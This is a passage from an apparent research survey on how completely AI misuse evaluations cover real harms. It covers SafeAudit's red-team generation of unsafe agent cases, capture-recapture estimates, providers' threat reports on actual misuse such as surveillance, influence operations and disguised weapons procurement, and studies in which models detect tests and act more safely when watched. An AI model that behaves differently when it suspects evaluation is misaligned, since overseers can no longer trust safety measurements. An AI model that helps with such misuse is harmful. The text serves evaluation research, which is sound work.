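The evaluator also has to decide which failures count as new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores novelty by distance from known requests and public benchmark patterns. Like other distance measures, this could count a known harm as new because it is worded differently. SafeAudit instead checks whether what was learned from the old failures would have prevented the new one.

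### How SafeAudit turns a benchmark into rules

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, built SafeAudit to check safety benchmarks for AI agents. Its scenarios mostly involve users with ordinary or ambiguous requests, and the harm comes from a wrong action, such as sending money to an out-of-date account number. The results are therefore more about accidents than misuse, but evaluators could apply the same method to harmful requests. It has five steps:

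1. A language model reads each benchmark case and writes a "MUST" or "MUST NOT" rule that would prevent the failure.
2. A program selects a small set of rules that together make the benchmark cases safe, and a person removes rules that repeat others.
3. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger, and identifies where each could go wrong.
4. The model turns these into specific requests, varying the user's job, the situation and how much the user leaves to the agent.
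5. The agent attempts the new cases with the rules in its instructions, and a judge model decides which cases are still unsafe.

The uncovered rate is the share of generated cases that are still unsafe after the last rule.

In one case, the user asked the agent to answer an invoice and use the payment link in the same email. The agent answered the right email but took the link from a different, possibly malicious email.

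### What SafeAudit found

Chen and colleagues audited three benchmarks: Agent-SafetyBench (everyday tasks), AgentHarm (harmful uses of tools) and ToolSafety (misuse of outside services). They chose four environments from each, such as email, travel or online shopping, and extracted seven to 20 rules per environment.

The experiment compared SafeAudit with two simpler generators. DirectGen prompts a model to list failures from a description of the tools, and SIRAJ starts from a fixed list of risks, such as property loss. Each method produced 500 cases per environment. The table gives simple averages of the uncovered rates.

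| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAudit, Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| SafeAudit, AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| SafeAudit, ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |
| SafeAudit, all 12 environments | 45% | 30% | 19% |
| SIRAJ, all 12 environments | 30% | 19% | 17% |
| DirectGen, all 12 environments | 23% | 9% | 8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks miss more than 20 percent of unsafe patterns. The average over the 36 combinations of environment and agent is 31 percent, but the rates range from 5.6 to 78 percent. Seventeen of the 36 are below 20 percent, including all 12 for AgentHarm, the benchmark closest to deliberate misuse. SafeAudit had the highest rate of the three methods in 31 combinations.

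Stronger agents had lower uncovered rates. In five Agent-SafetyBench environments, the rate ranged from 6.6 to 13.4 percent for GPT-5 and from 27.8 to 46.4 percent for Qwen3-32B. Both models are well behind the current frontier.

### Why the uncovered rate is not a share of misuse

The uncovered rate is

$$\text{uncovered rate} = \frac{\text{generated cases still unsafe after all the rules}}{\text{all generated cases}}$$

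Both numbers depend on which cases the generator produces. If 100 of 500 cases are still unsafe, the rate is 20 percent. If the generator then adds 500 routine cases that the agent handles safely, the rate falls to 10 percent, although the benchmark hasn't changed. The formula also doesn't account for how often real users send such requests.

An uncovered rate of 20 percent also doesn't mean the benchmark covers the other 80 percent, because the agent may have handled many of those cases safely without any rules. A better denominator would be the cases that were unsafe before the agent received the rules. If there were 250 of these and 100 of them are still unsafe afterward, the rules miss 40 percent of the failures.

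SafeAudit's generator also looks for difficult cases. Unlike DirectGen, it is instructed to discard patterns that simple rules would block. This helps SafeAudit find gaps and probably explains part of its lead, but it makes the rate a poor estimate of how large the gaps are.

The rate also depends on the agent. It averages 9 percent for GPT-5 and 39 percent for Qwen3-32B across the same five Agent-SafetyBench environments. As on SafePro, weak agents can also look safer than they are. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 56 to 72 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 84 to 92 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

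### How rule wording and the judge affect the result

A broad rule can prevent more of the new failures than a narrow one. Suppose a test set contains one request for help concealing a loss from auditors. A rule against helping to conceal losses might block every other such request, while a rule against the method used in that request would miss the rest. But a rule can be too broad to work. Chen and colleagues found that rules such as "MUST verify all data" were ineffective because they don't address the specific cause of a failure.

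Changing the judge from a fine-tuned Qwen model to GPT-4.1 lowered the uncovered rate for email from 56 to 46 percent and raised it for banking from 38 to 44 percent. SafeAudit stayed ahead of the baseline under both judges in all four environments tested, but its lead in email fell from 25 points to 12.

The number of rules can also matter. The paper's algorithm tests each case with one rule at a time and permanently drops the case the first time the judge calls the result safe. If the agent's behaviour varies between runs, each added rule is another chance to drop a case by luck. A case that the agent fails in 90 percent of runs, whatever the rule, has a 48 percent chance of remaining after seven rules and a 12 percent chance of remaining after 20. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order of the rules, the rate varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points. If they used the algorithm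 as written, order alone should make no difference, so this variation suggests that chance plays a substantial part.

### New kinds of failure and larger budgets

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the uncovered cases were new kinds of failure. GPT-5-mini classified each case by how the fault arises (five options), the stage where it occurs (four options), and the detail that separates the right action from the wrong one, such as a person's role. A case counted as new if no benchmark case matched it on all three.

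In most environments, more than half of SafeAudit's uncovered cases followed patterns missing from the benchmark. On ToolSafety, the share was about 40 to 55 percent. The remaining cases matched patterns already in the benchmark, so they reveal a weak rule or an agent that can't apply it, not a gap in the benchmark. The paper also gives a figure of about 11 percent for novel patterns, probably as a share of all generated cases.

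It is easier to generate novel cases when the benchmark is small. SafeAudit's highest score, about 85 percent, came in AgentHarm's drugs environment, which has only 20 cases based on five scenarios. The two simpler generators scored about 65 percent there.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a larger budget in two environments by taking the first 10, 20 and so on up to 100 cases from a pool of 1,000. The uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. This rate is a share of the cases tested, so it rises only if later cases fail more often than earlier ones, even though the number of uncovered cases can only grow with the budget. A level rate means that new cases are failing at a steady rate, which doesn't show that the search is running out of new kinds of failure. To show that, an evaluator would have to count distinct kinds, as in a Good-Turing estimate.

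### Estimating what two red teams both missed

Researchers can use two independent searches to estimate how many failures neither has found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with frogs. A researcher catches some, marks and releases them, and then checks what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one red team finds 60 types of failure, a second finds 50, and 20 types appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's types. If it is equally likely to find any type, its 50 types are also a third of the total:

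$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{20} = 150$$

Together the teams found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 types, so an estimated 60 remain unfound. Geer recommends a correction for small samples, which gives

$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{61 \times 51}{21} - 1 \approx 147$$

A standard 95 percent interval around this figure runs from about 109 to 186.

The estimate is too low if both teams find the same obvious failures. In this invented example, 290 types exist, but the totals are the same as before:

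| | Types that exist | Found by team 1 | Found by team 2 | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 30 | 20 | 24 | 16 | 30 |
| Obscure | 260 | 40 | 26 | 4 | 260 |
| Together | 290 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 |

The combined estimate misses almost half the types because most of the overlap comes from the obvious ones. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer. Geer cites a 1993 study by Vander Wiel and Votta that recommends this, provided more than one reviewer finds some of the faults in each group. With only four shared obscure types, the estimate of 260 would be very uncertain in practice.

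The estimate would be too high if the teams had different specialities, such as chemistry and accounting, because they would share few findings. Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the evaluator fails to notice that both teams found five of the 20 shared types, the estimate rises from 150 to 200.

Two runs of one model don't count as two independent teams because they share the model's blind spots, even though, as the security company Snyk points out, AI reviews of the same code can vary between runs.

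### Six conditions from incomplete agent logs

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on a problem with a known answer. Several logs recorded an AI agent's actions, and each log lost some records. Theodoro estimated the total number of actions from the overlap between logs, then compared the estimate with the true count.

In the main experiment, the 95 percent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, so the success rate is 97 percent without them and 90 percent if they all count as failures. The estimate came from comparing the agent's activity logs with a separate record of the final state. When it instead came from two activity logs, which lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs.

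The paper sets out six conditions. The middle column shows how often the interval contained the true count when a condition did not hold, based mostly on simulations. The last column adapts each condition to red teams.

| Condition for logs | Result without it | Equivalent for red teams |
|---|---|---|
| No counter already numbers every action | No estimate needed | No complete list of failure types exists |
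| Records of the same action match exactly | 89% and 40% in two environments | Experts can tell when two findings are the same type |
| At least two logs itemise every route an action can take, and no log loses whole batches | 76% with an unlisted route, 47% with lost batches | At least two teams search every field, and no team skips a field |
| One log is of a different kind | 4% | One team works differently, for example by studying past cases |
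| Actions that the similar logs both miss are as visible to the different log as other actions | 19% | Failures that the other teams miss are as easy for this team to find as other failures |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% | The interval allows for teams missing a whole group of related types |

Theodoro stresses that the estimates did not reliably reveal these failures, so an evaluator has to check the conditions by examining how the logs or teams work. The main experiment used only one test system. The conditions would probably be harder for red teams to meet because types of misuse, unlike log entries, cannot carry exact identifiers.

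### Uses in security audits

Geer suggested applying capture-recapture to three or more independent penetration tests, in which security professionals try to break into the same system. Theodoro cites two recent projects that use capture-recapture with language models. One estimates how complete an AI security audit is by treating each of several approaches as a separate sample. The other estimates the number of labelling errors using several model judges, but its intervals were too wide to improve on a simple count. Neither project counts types of harmful request.

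Individual experts can miss many flaws in a real penetration test. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals searched a university network of about 8,000 machines and together found 49 different flaws. Most of the ten found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

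Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many flaws remained, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The ten made 69 valid findings. At least 12 of these were the two common flaws, which leaves at most 57 findings for the other 47 flaws. At least 37 flaws therefore had a single finder, and at most ten had two. Chao's formula, with ten people in place of the number of requests, gives a minimum of

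$$\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{37^2}{2 \times 10} \approx 62$$

unfound flaws, more than the ten professionals found together. The figure is uncertain because the participants had different skills and a scoring system that rewarded complex flaws. Still, if misuse is similar, one or two experts per profession will miss a great deal.

Another method suits developers who fix each failure before searching again. If two searches of equal effort find $n_1$ and then $n_2$ failures, the original number was about $n_1^2/(n_1-n_2)$. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, give an invented example with 800 findings and then 720, for an estimate of 8,000 flaws. But the estimate is very sensitive to the second count, and would double to 16,000 if the second search had found 760.

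### What domain experts find that others miss

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), an early paper on automated searches for failures, reports finding tens of thousands. But it recommends automation as a complement to manual testing and does not claim that the method will find every critical oversight.

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that automation searches a fixed list of harms faster than people do but can't detect that a harm is missing from the list. The paper compares this with cryptography, where researchers spent about two decades judging systems by their mathematics. A 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and exploited procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later discovered new classes of attack.

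SafeAudit is partial evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Its automated search started from possible workflows instead of a list of risks, which let it find patterns that the benchmarks lacked. But the search still needed a description of the tools, and the gaps in professional knowledge that ORQA found would limit the workflows a model could list.

Gaikwad also translated 75 harmful requests into five languages and sent them to Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in the 375 translated attempts (9.3 percent). Because the requests were the same, the experiment found no new types of harm. No native speaker checked the labels. Gaikwad cites stronger evidence from UbuntuGuard, a test based on questions from 155 African domain experts, which found that English-centred benchmarks overstate safety in other languages. That comparison can't separate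 the effects of expertise and language.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a workshop where clinicians and computer scientists looked for realistic clinical questions that led to harmful answers. It reports that clinicians help identify failures that developers without clinical expertise may not recognise. However, the two groups worked together, so the workshop had no separate team of non-clinicians for comparison. It also assumed that users meant no harm.

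Recent system cards use experts mainly to judge what a model can do, not whether it refuses. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment, that conclusion rests mostly on weaknesses seen in expert and non-expert red teaming, including poor strategic judgement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, attributes the conclusion to the model's hard-to-catch mistakes. An evaluator without the relevant training could easily mistake a flawed answer for competent help.

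OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than the previous model to difficult requests from real use and human red teaming. Because the result combines both sources, it doesn't show what domain experts contributed.

Experts don't always find more than automated systems. In the penetration test, the best AI agent, which used models from 2025, found nine valid flaws and ranked ahead of nine of the ten professionals. But the agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces.

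Few red teams seem to include specialists from outside computer science. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), none of the 22 practitioners interviewed reported working with such experts on red teaming. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said experts from different fields need to supply the first problems and principles for automated tools, which can then build on them.

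A direct comparison of experts and generalists would give both teams the same model, instructions and number of hours. Reviewers who don't know which team wrote each request would sort the successful ones into types, then count the types that only one team found. None of these studies made this comparison for harmful requests.

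## Records of real misuse in specialist work

A successful red-team attack shows that a model can give harmful help, but not that anyone outside the test has asked for it. Evidence of real requests comes from providers' summaries of private conversations, their reports on banned accounts, public chat logs, and collections of reported incidents. These records can reveal types of request that nobody thought to list. They are also the only direct evidence for the frequencies used in the weighted coverage formulas, although each kind of record distorts those frequencies.

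### How Clio summarises private conversations

Providers hold the conversations that an evaluator would most like to sample, but reading them at random would expose users' private and business affairs. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's way around this, a system in which a language model does most of the reading. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
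2. **Cluster.** A program groups conversations whose features have similar meanings.
3. **Describe.** A model writes a short summary of each cluster.
4. **Aggregate.** The system removes clusters that contain too few conversations or users, checks the remaining summaries for private details, and arranges related clusters into a hierarchy.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries of conversation clusters, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. In the privacy check, a model grades each summary from 1 (contains direct identifiers) to 5 (contains only general details).

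The minimum size protects individuals, but it hides rare types of misuse. In a sample of one million conversations, a type needs to make up at least one conversation in 20,000 to reach the minimum of 50. Suppose there are 500 types of professional misuse that each make up one conversation in 100,000. Together they would account for 5,000 conversations, but each type would have only about ten. The system would either remove them or merge them into larger clusters of ordinary work. A type this rare would need a sample of about six million conversations to have a good chance of reaching 50, even if the clustering program grouped every example correctly.

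Removing small clusters also prevents a Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass from the published clusters, because it removes the types that appear only once or twice, which the estimate relies on. A provider could count these types before removing them and publish the counts without describing the types.

A summary may also leave out what made a request harmful. When a user asks for a write-up of a load test that nobody ran, the model could summarize the request as "help with an engineering report" if it doesn't detect that there are no measurements.

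*Clio* lists two remaining privacy risks. Personal details could survive several stages if the safeguards fail in the same way, and aggregate data could reveal something sensitive about a whole community. The second risk probably grows as clusters get narrower, so providers have a reason not to publish the detail that evaluators of specialist misuse need.

### Use by occupation as a base rate

Anthropic's Economic Index uses privacy-preserving analysis to match ordinary conversations with the company's models to O\*NET tasks. Its data for February 2026 cover one million conversations from Claude.ai and Anthropic's API. The Decoder reported that coding was the most common use, at 35 percent. The ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, down from 24 percent three months earlier, so use was spreading to more kinds of work. Anthropic (2026) still found, in its March report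 on these data, that early adoption was concentrated in a relatively small set of specialised tasks and occupations.

These figures describe all use, and misuse may be distributed quite differently. If $u_i$ is field $i$'s share of all conversations and $m_i$ is the share of that field's conversations that involve misuse, the field's share of misuse is

$$p_i = \frac{u_i m_i}{\sum_j u_j m_j}$$

The Economic Index can supply each field's share of conversations, $u_i$, but not its rate of misuse, $m_i$. Suppose that coding makes up 35 percent of conversations and accounting 2 percent, and that misuse occurs in one coding conversation in 5,000 and one accounting conversation in 500. A million conversations would then contain 70 cases of misuse in coding and 40 in accounting. Accounting would have 5 percent of the two fields' conversations but 36 percent of their misuse.

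An occupation's AI use is still a better rough base rate for misuse than the number of people it employs, because a profession that rarely uses AI has few opportunities to misuse it. But the usage shares apply to one company's customers, and they depend on which products the sample includes. Coding, for example, is moving from Claude.ai to the programming interface. The June edition from Anthropic (2026) reports chat and Cowork conversations separately from use of the programming interface, which makes such shifts easier to see.

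### Which fields appear in threat reports

Providers also publish threat reports about people they caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes 43 cases, counting each company accused of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers) as one.

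OpenAI tends to publish shorter reports more often. The contents of its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, list three entries on scams, four on covert influence operations and one on "virtual targeting". Three later OpenAI reports cover only influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one campaign, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October, describes two. In August, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Cambodian operation that ran romance, investment and fake-police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

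| Area | Anthropic cases | OpenAI cases | Specialist work in Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or "virtual targeting" | 10 | 1 | Software and telecommunications engineering, intelligence analysis |
| Influence operations | 9 | 9 | Journalism, advertising, staff management |
| Illicit distillation | 7 | 0 | Machine learning |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | Aerospace, naval and electronic engineering, procurement |
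| Cyber operations | 5 | 0 | Computer security |
| Biology and toxins | 5 | 0 | Virology, protein design |
| Scams | 1 | 4 | App development |
| Total | 43 | 14 | |

Google's reports concentrate on cyber operations. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous multi-agent systems. The May edition covers uses such as exploiting software vulnerabilities and gaining initial access to networks.

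In Anthropic's report, five cases are cyber operations and one is a scam. At least three of the surveillance cases also involved malicious software, and some of the cyber cases involved fraud, such as selling stolen card details. Four cases involve engineering, counting only the design of weapons or their control software. Two involve toxins that researchers were redesigning largely as possible medicines, work that overlaps with pharmacology. None has accounting or industrial chemistry as its main subject.

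The headings also don't show that some of the misuse involved ordinary professional tasks. In one influence operation, a user had Claude write employment contracts that required political loyalty and score staff to help decide whom to dismiss. A consultant building a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service had Claude remove a warrant requirement from part of the software. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to draft tender documents and supplier emails that disguised who would receive the goods. Anthropic notes that such procurement is hard to detect because each request looks mundane.

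A test set organised by the headings in the table could easily miss all three. An evaluator could add each as a request type, for example "removing a legal check from a surveillance system". One well-documented case is enough to show that a type belongs in the harm space.

### Why a count of cases is not a frequency

The cases differ enormously in size. A network of dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages over two weeks and talked to at least 25,000 people. A political campaign in Kenya consisted of several sessions in which one user asked for batches of 50 social media posts. Each counts as one case in the table. If an evaluator counted messages instead, the dating network would probably outweigh every other case except those involving distillation, and frequency-weighted coverage would depend mostly on whether the test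 set included that scam.

Both counts are valid. The number of messages measures how often the model has a chance to refuse, while the number of cases is closer to the number of people or groups attempting misuse. An evaluator has to choose one unit before estimating frequencies and use the same unit when scoring the test set.

Some misuse also can't be detected from a single request. The dating apps' instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation showed that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. A group in Yemen working on guided rockets split its requests across many sessions so that none revealed the whole purpose. A system that classifies conversations one at a time would undercount both kinds of misuse, even if its judge were very accurate.

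Severity is no easier to compare, because each area has its own measure. Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. Of the nine influence cases, one is in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four, and one is unrated. For cyber operations, Anthropic considers how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth. For the weapons in one drone project, it uses Technology Readiness Levels, which measure how close a technology is to practical use. These measures can't be converted into one another, so they do not supply the severity weights $s_i$.

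A model's help on a dangerous subject isn't always dangerous. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Safety filters on the stronger models confined the work to two weak ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. An evaluator assigning a severity weight to this type of misuse has to decide whether to base it on the subject, the help a weak model gave, or the help a stronger one could give.

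### How detection shapes the record

A case reaches a threat report only if something draws attention to an account, investigators conclude that it broke the rules, and the company decides to publish. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Choosing novel cases tends to exclude common misuse, such as fake invoices. In the PDF version of Anthropic's report, scams and fraud take up four pages, while cyber operations take up 37.

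Such choices probably explain much of the difference between the two companies' totals. Scams make up four of OpenAI's 14 cases but only one of Anthropic's 43. The companies' users may also differ, but probably not enough to make fraud's share of misuse 12 times as large on OpenAI's service as on Anthropic's.

Investigators also find more of the kinds of misuse they look for. At least four of the six weapons cases came from internal investigations into suspected weapons development. For biology, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Other cases began with tips, including one from OpenAI about Kenya. Many of the accounts had used proxies or false identities to get around regional restrictions. An accountant in a supported country who asks once for help hiding a loss,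 from an ordinary paid account, would give investigators none of these reasons to look.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model for cyberattacks and another 1,000 for accounting fraud. If the provider catches 30 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, it will ban 300 accounts for cyberattacks and 10 for accounting fraud. Accounting fraud would make up half of the misuse but only about 3 percent of the bans.

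Detecting one kind of misuse can also make later cases of it easier to find. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then used the results to update its classifiers and extend its other detection methods. These changes should increase the number of cyber cases found in later years even if the amount of misuse stays the same. The 832 accounts are a useful lower bound on cyber misuse, but we can't use them to compare its frequency with that of professional misuse, because the study included only accounts banned under the cyber rules.

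In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's biological safety filter let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from building known biological weapons. A count of blocked requests would have left out nearly all of this work. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules.

Some misuse does not appear in a provider's records. One platform for life scientists used a service that keeps no conversation data, and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The Malian surveillance system runs on local models, so banning its developer did not shut it down. As a provider's safeguards improve, more of the remaining misuse may happen where that provider cannot see it.

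Comparing two providers' records by capture-recapture would not solve this. Providers share tips and technical indicators, so when one finds a case, it becomes easier for the other to find. The extra overlap would make the estimated total too low.

### Public logs and incident collections

Researchers can search every conversation in a public log, so their findings don't depend on what a provider chooses to publish. WildChat is one of the largest such logs. At the rates Yu and colleagues used, it would contain about 8,000 queries involving violence and extremism and 500 involving self-harm, but only a handful of any narrow professional type.

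The people in the log are also unusual, because WildChat gave them free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers collect and share their conversations. Someone planning to deceive an auditor has a good reason to avoid such a service, and a professional whose employer provides an AI system doesn't need a free one. The log therefore probably over-represents curious users testing the model's limits and under-represents misuse at work.

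A general filter would be little help in finding those few examples. Judging by its score on ExpGuard, OpenAI's moderation filter probably catches only about one harmful specialist request in 400, so a researcher who ran it on data containing ten such requests would almost certainly find none.

Incident collections depend on somebody noticing the harm. The AI Incident Database gathers public reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems, largely from the news. RealHarm, a collection of failures by deployed language-model applications, also draws on publicly reported incidents. Both include deliberate misuse as well as accidents, such as a company's chatbot giving a customer false information. They are useful for checking whether a test set has overlooked a kind of harm that is already public.

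Collections of AI incidents are a poor guide to how often misuse happens because they follow press coverage. A chatbot that insults a customer is easy to report, since a screenshot proves it. A falsified inspection report becomes news only if someone discovers the fraud, and it enters a collection only if someone also learns that a model helped to write it. Counting the articles about each incident would make the estimate of frequency worse, because that measures how interesting the story was.

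### What an empty record can show

A lack of recorded cases is stronger evidence that a misuse isn't happening when that misuse is more likely to be recorded. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts at one kind of accounting fraud, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a threat report. The chance that no attempt appears is about 90 percent. If an evaluator initially thought it equally likely that this fraud was happening on that scale or not at all, finding no cases should lower their probability that it is happening only from 50 to about 48 percent. If each of 1,000 attempts at a kind of cyberattack had a 1 in 100 chance of being reported, the chance of finding no reports would be only about 1 in 23,000, so finding none would be strong evidence that such attacks weren't happening on that scale.

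The rule of three gives a similar result for logs. If experts read a random sample of a million conversations and found no examples of a type, its frequency would be at most about three in a million. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still receive 300 such requests daily. If the researcher instead searched the sample with a filter that catches one example in 400 and found none, the frequency could be as high as about one conversation in 800. The rarest and most severe requests may therefore be absent from every available record, so evaluators have to use expert judgement to include them in test sets.

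Only records of real misuse can show how often people ask a model for help with professional misconduct. An occupational database gives the number of accountants, and a professional code lists what they must not do, but neither tracks these requests.

Providers could correct part of the detection bias by having experts read a random sample of the conversations that their detectors did *not* flag. Suppose a service has $N$ accounting conversations, its detectors flag $n_f$ of them, and experts confirm misuse in $m_f$ of those. If the experts then find $x$ cases in a random sample of $n$ unflagged conversations, the estimated total is

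$$\hat M = m_f + (N - n_f)\,\frac{x}{n}$$

If detectors flag 50 of 200,000 conversations, reviewers confirm 40 of those as misuse, and a sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations contains five more cases, the estimated total is about 240 cases. The detectors would have caught one case in six. Because the estimate rests on the five cases in the sample, its 95 percent interval is wide, from about 100 to 500, but it is still far more informative than the 40 confirmed cases alone.

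Repeating this for each profession would give evaluators the misuse rates that the Economic Index lacks. Accountants, pharmacologists and engineers would have to read several thousand conversations in each field, under privacy rules strict enough for users to accept. They would also miss misuse that is visible only across several sessions, unless they sampled whole accounts.

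## Synthetic tests compared with real conversations

Few evaluators can see records of real misuse, so most test models on synthetic requests and assume that the results carry over to real users. This assumption can fail because the synthetic requests cover different topics from real ones, because real users word their requests differently and send them partway through longer conversations, or because the model detects the test.

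Differences in topic distort a coverage estimate most directly. If an evaluator takes the shares $p_i$ from the test set instead of from real use, types missing from the test set get a share of zero, and frequency-weighted coverage is always 100 percent.

Differences in wording and context can make a type count as covered when the test reveals little about how the model handles it in practice. If $w_i$ is the share of real requests of type $i$ that resemble the test's requests closely enough for the result to carry over, the coverage that remains is

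$$\sum_{i \in T} p_i w_i$$

Suppose a test set covers 64 percent of misuse by type, but half of the real requests in those types come late in long conversations, where the model behaves differently than it does in the tests. The test results then apply to only 32 percent of misuse.

When a model detects that it is being tested, the test set's coverage stays the same, but the measured unsafe rate becomes misleading. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 1 percent of requests it identifies as tests and 5 percent of all others. If it identifies 60 percent of the test requests, the measured unsafe rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 percent. If it misidentifies only 5 percent of real requests as tests, the unsafe rate in real use is about 4.8 percent.

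### Overt wording and repeated requests

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, audited AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, and found that phrases announcing bad intentions, such as "without getting caught", appeared unusually often. They argue that real attackers rarely write like this. Their word counts don't include any real attacks, so this claim is plausible but unmeasured. It does fit the cases in Anthropic's threat report, where a procurement manager's requests looked mundane. An accountant hiding a loss is more likely to ask for help wording a note on valuation than for help committing fraud.

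The audit also found that over 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 requests are almost identical to another request in the set. At a looser threshold, only 11 percent are unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of school maths problems. This duplication is another reason not to treat AdvBench as 520 independent tests. HarmBench has fewer duplicates, with 16 percent at the looser threshold, compared with 3.5 percent for maths problems.

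Kaur compared the same two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The average embedding similarity was 0.19 between requests within the benchmarks and 0.055 between benchmark requests and real queries. This is weak evidence of a gap in coverage, because the real queries were mostly ordinary use, and harmful requests should differ from ordinary ones. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks.

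### When a model detects the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises studies that link it with safer-looking behaviour. Models whose written reasoning mentions a test refuse more often and get inflated safety scores. In other experiments, altering a model's internal representation of being in a test changed its willingness to help with harmful requests, which is better evidence that awareness causes the difference in behaviour.

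The effect varies a lot between models and requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models, 24 of which detected tests better than chance. Presenting requests as hypothetical lowered the rate of firm refusals by 5.8 percentage points. On HarmBench, 21 of 140 effects of framing were statistically significant, and compliance rose by as much as 30 points. A model's ability to detect tests was only weakly related to most measures of how its behaviour changed, so an evaluator can't measure awareness once and use it to correct the rate of unsafe responses.

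The problem may get worse as models improve. According to Transformer, the safety lab Apollo Research found higher rates of evaluation awareness when it tested GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. Those tests concerned the model's own misbehaviour, but the same doubt applies to a low rate of unsafe responses to misuse requests if the model recognises the requests as tests.

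### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, introduced a method called Deployment Simulation that avoids writing requests altogether. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. The method has five steps:

1. Remove identifying information from recent conversations with the current model, and draw user messages from them at random.
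2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
3. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of bad behaviour, and use a grader model to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Requests from real conversations match recent use in topic and wording, so coverage depends mainly on how many messages the developer replays and whether the graders recognise harm.

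Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories, of which 11 covered harmful content or harmful responses to vulnerable users and nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the results of using a tool.

The sample leaves out much professional use. It excludes conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the Codex coding agent, as well as temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and conversations of users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. An accountant disguising a loss might well attach a spreadsheet, use an employer's account or choose a temporary chat. Replaying more conversations from the same sample would not cover these uses.

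### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They filed revised predictions on April 20, after making the simulation more realistic. The model was already public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

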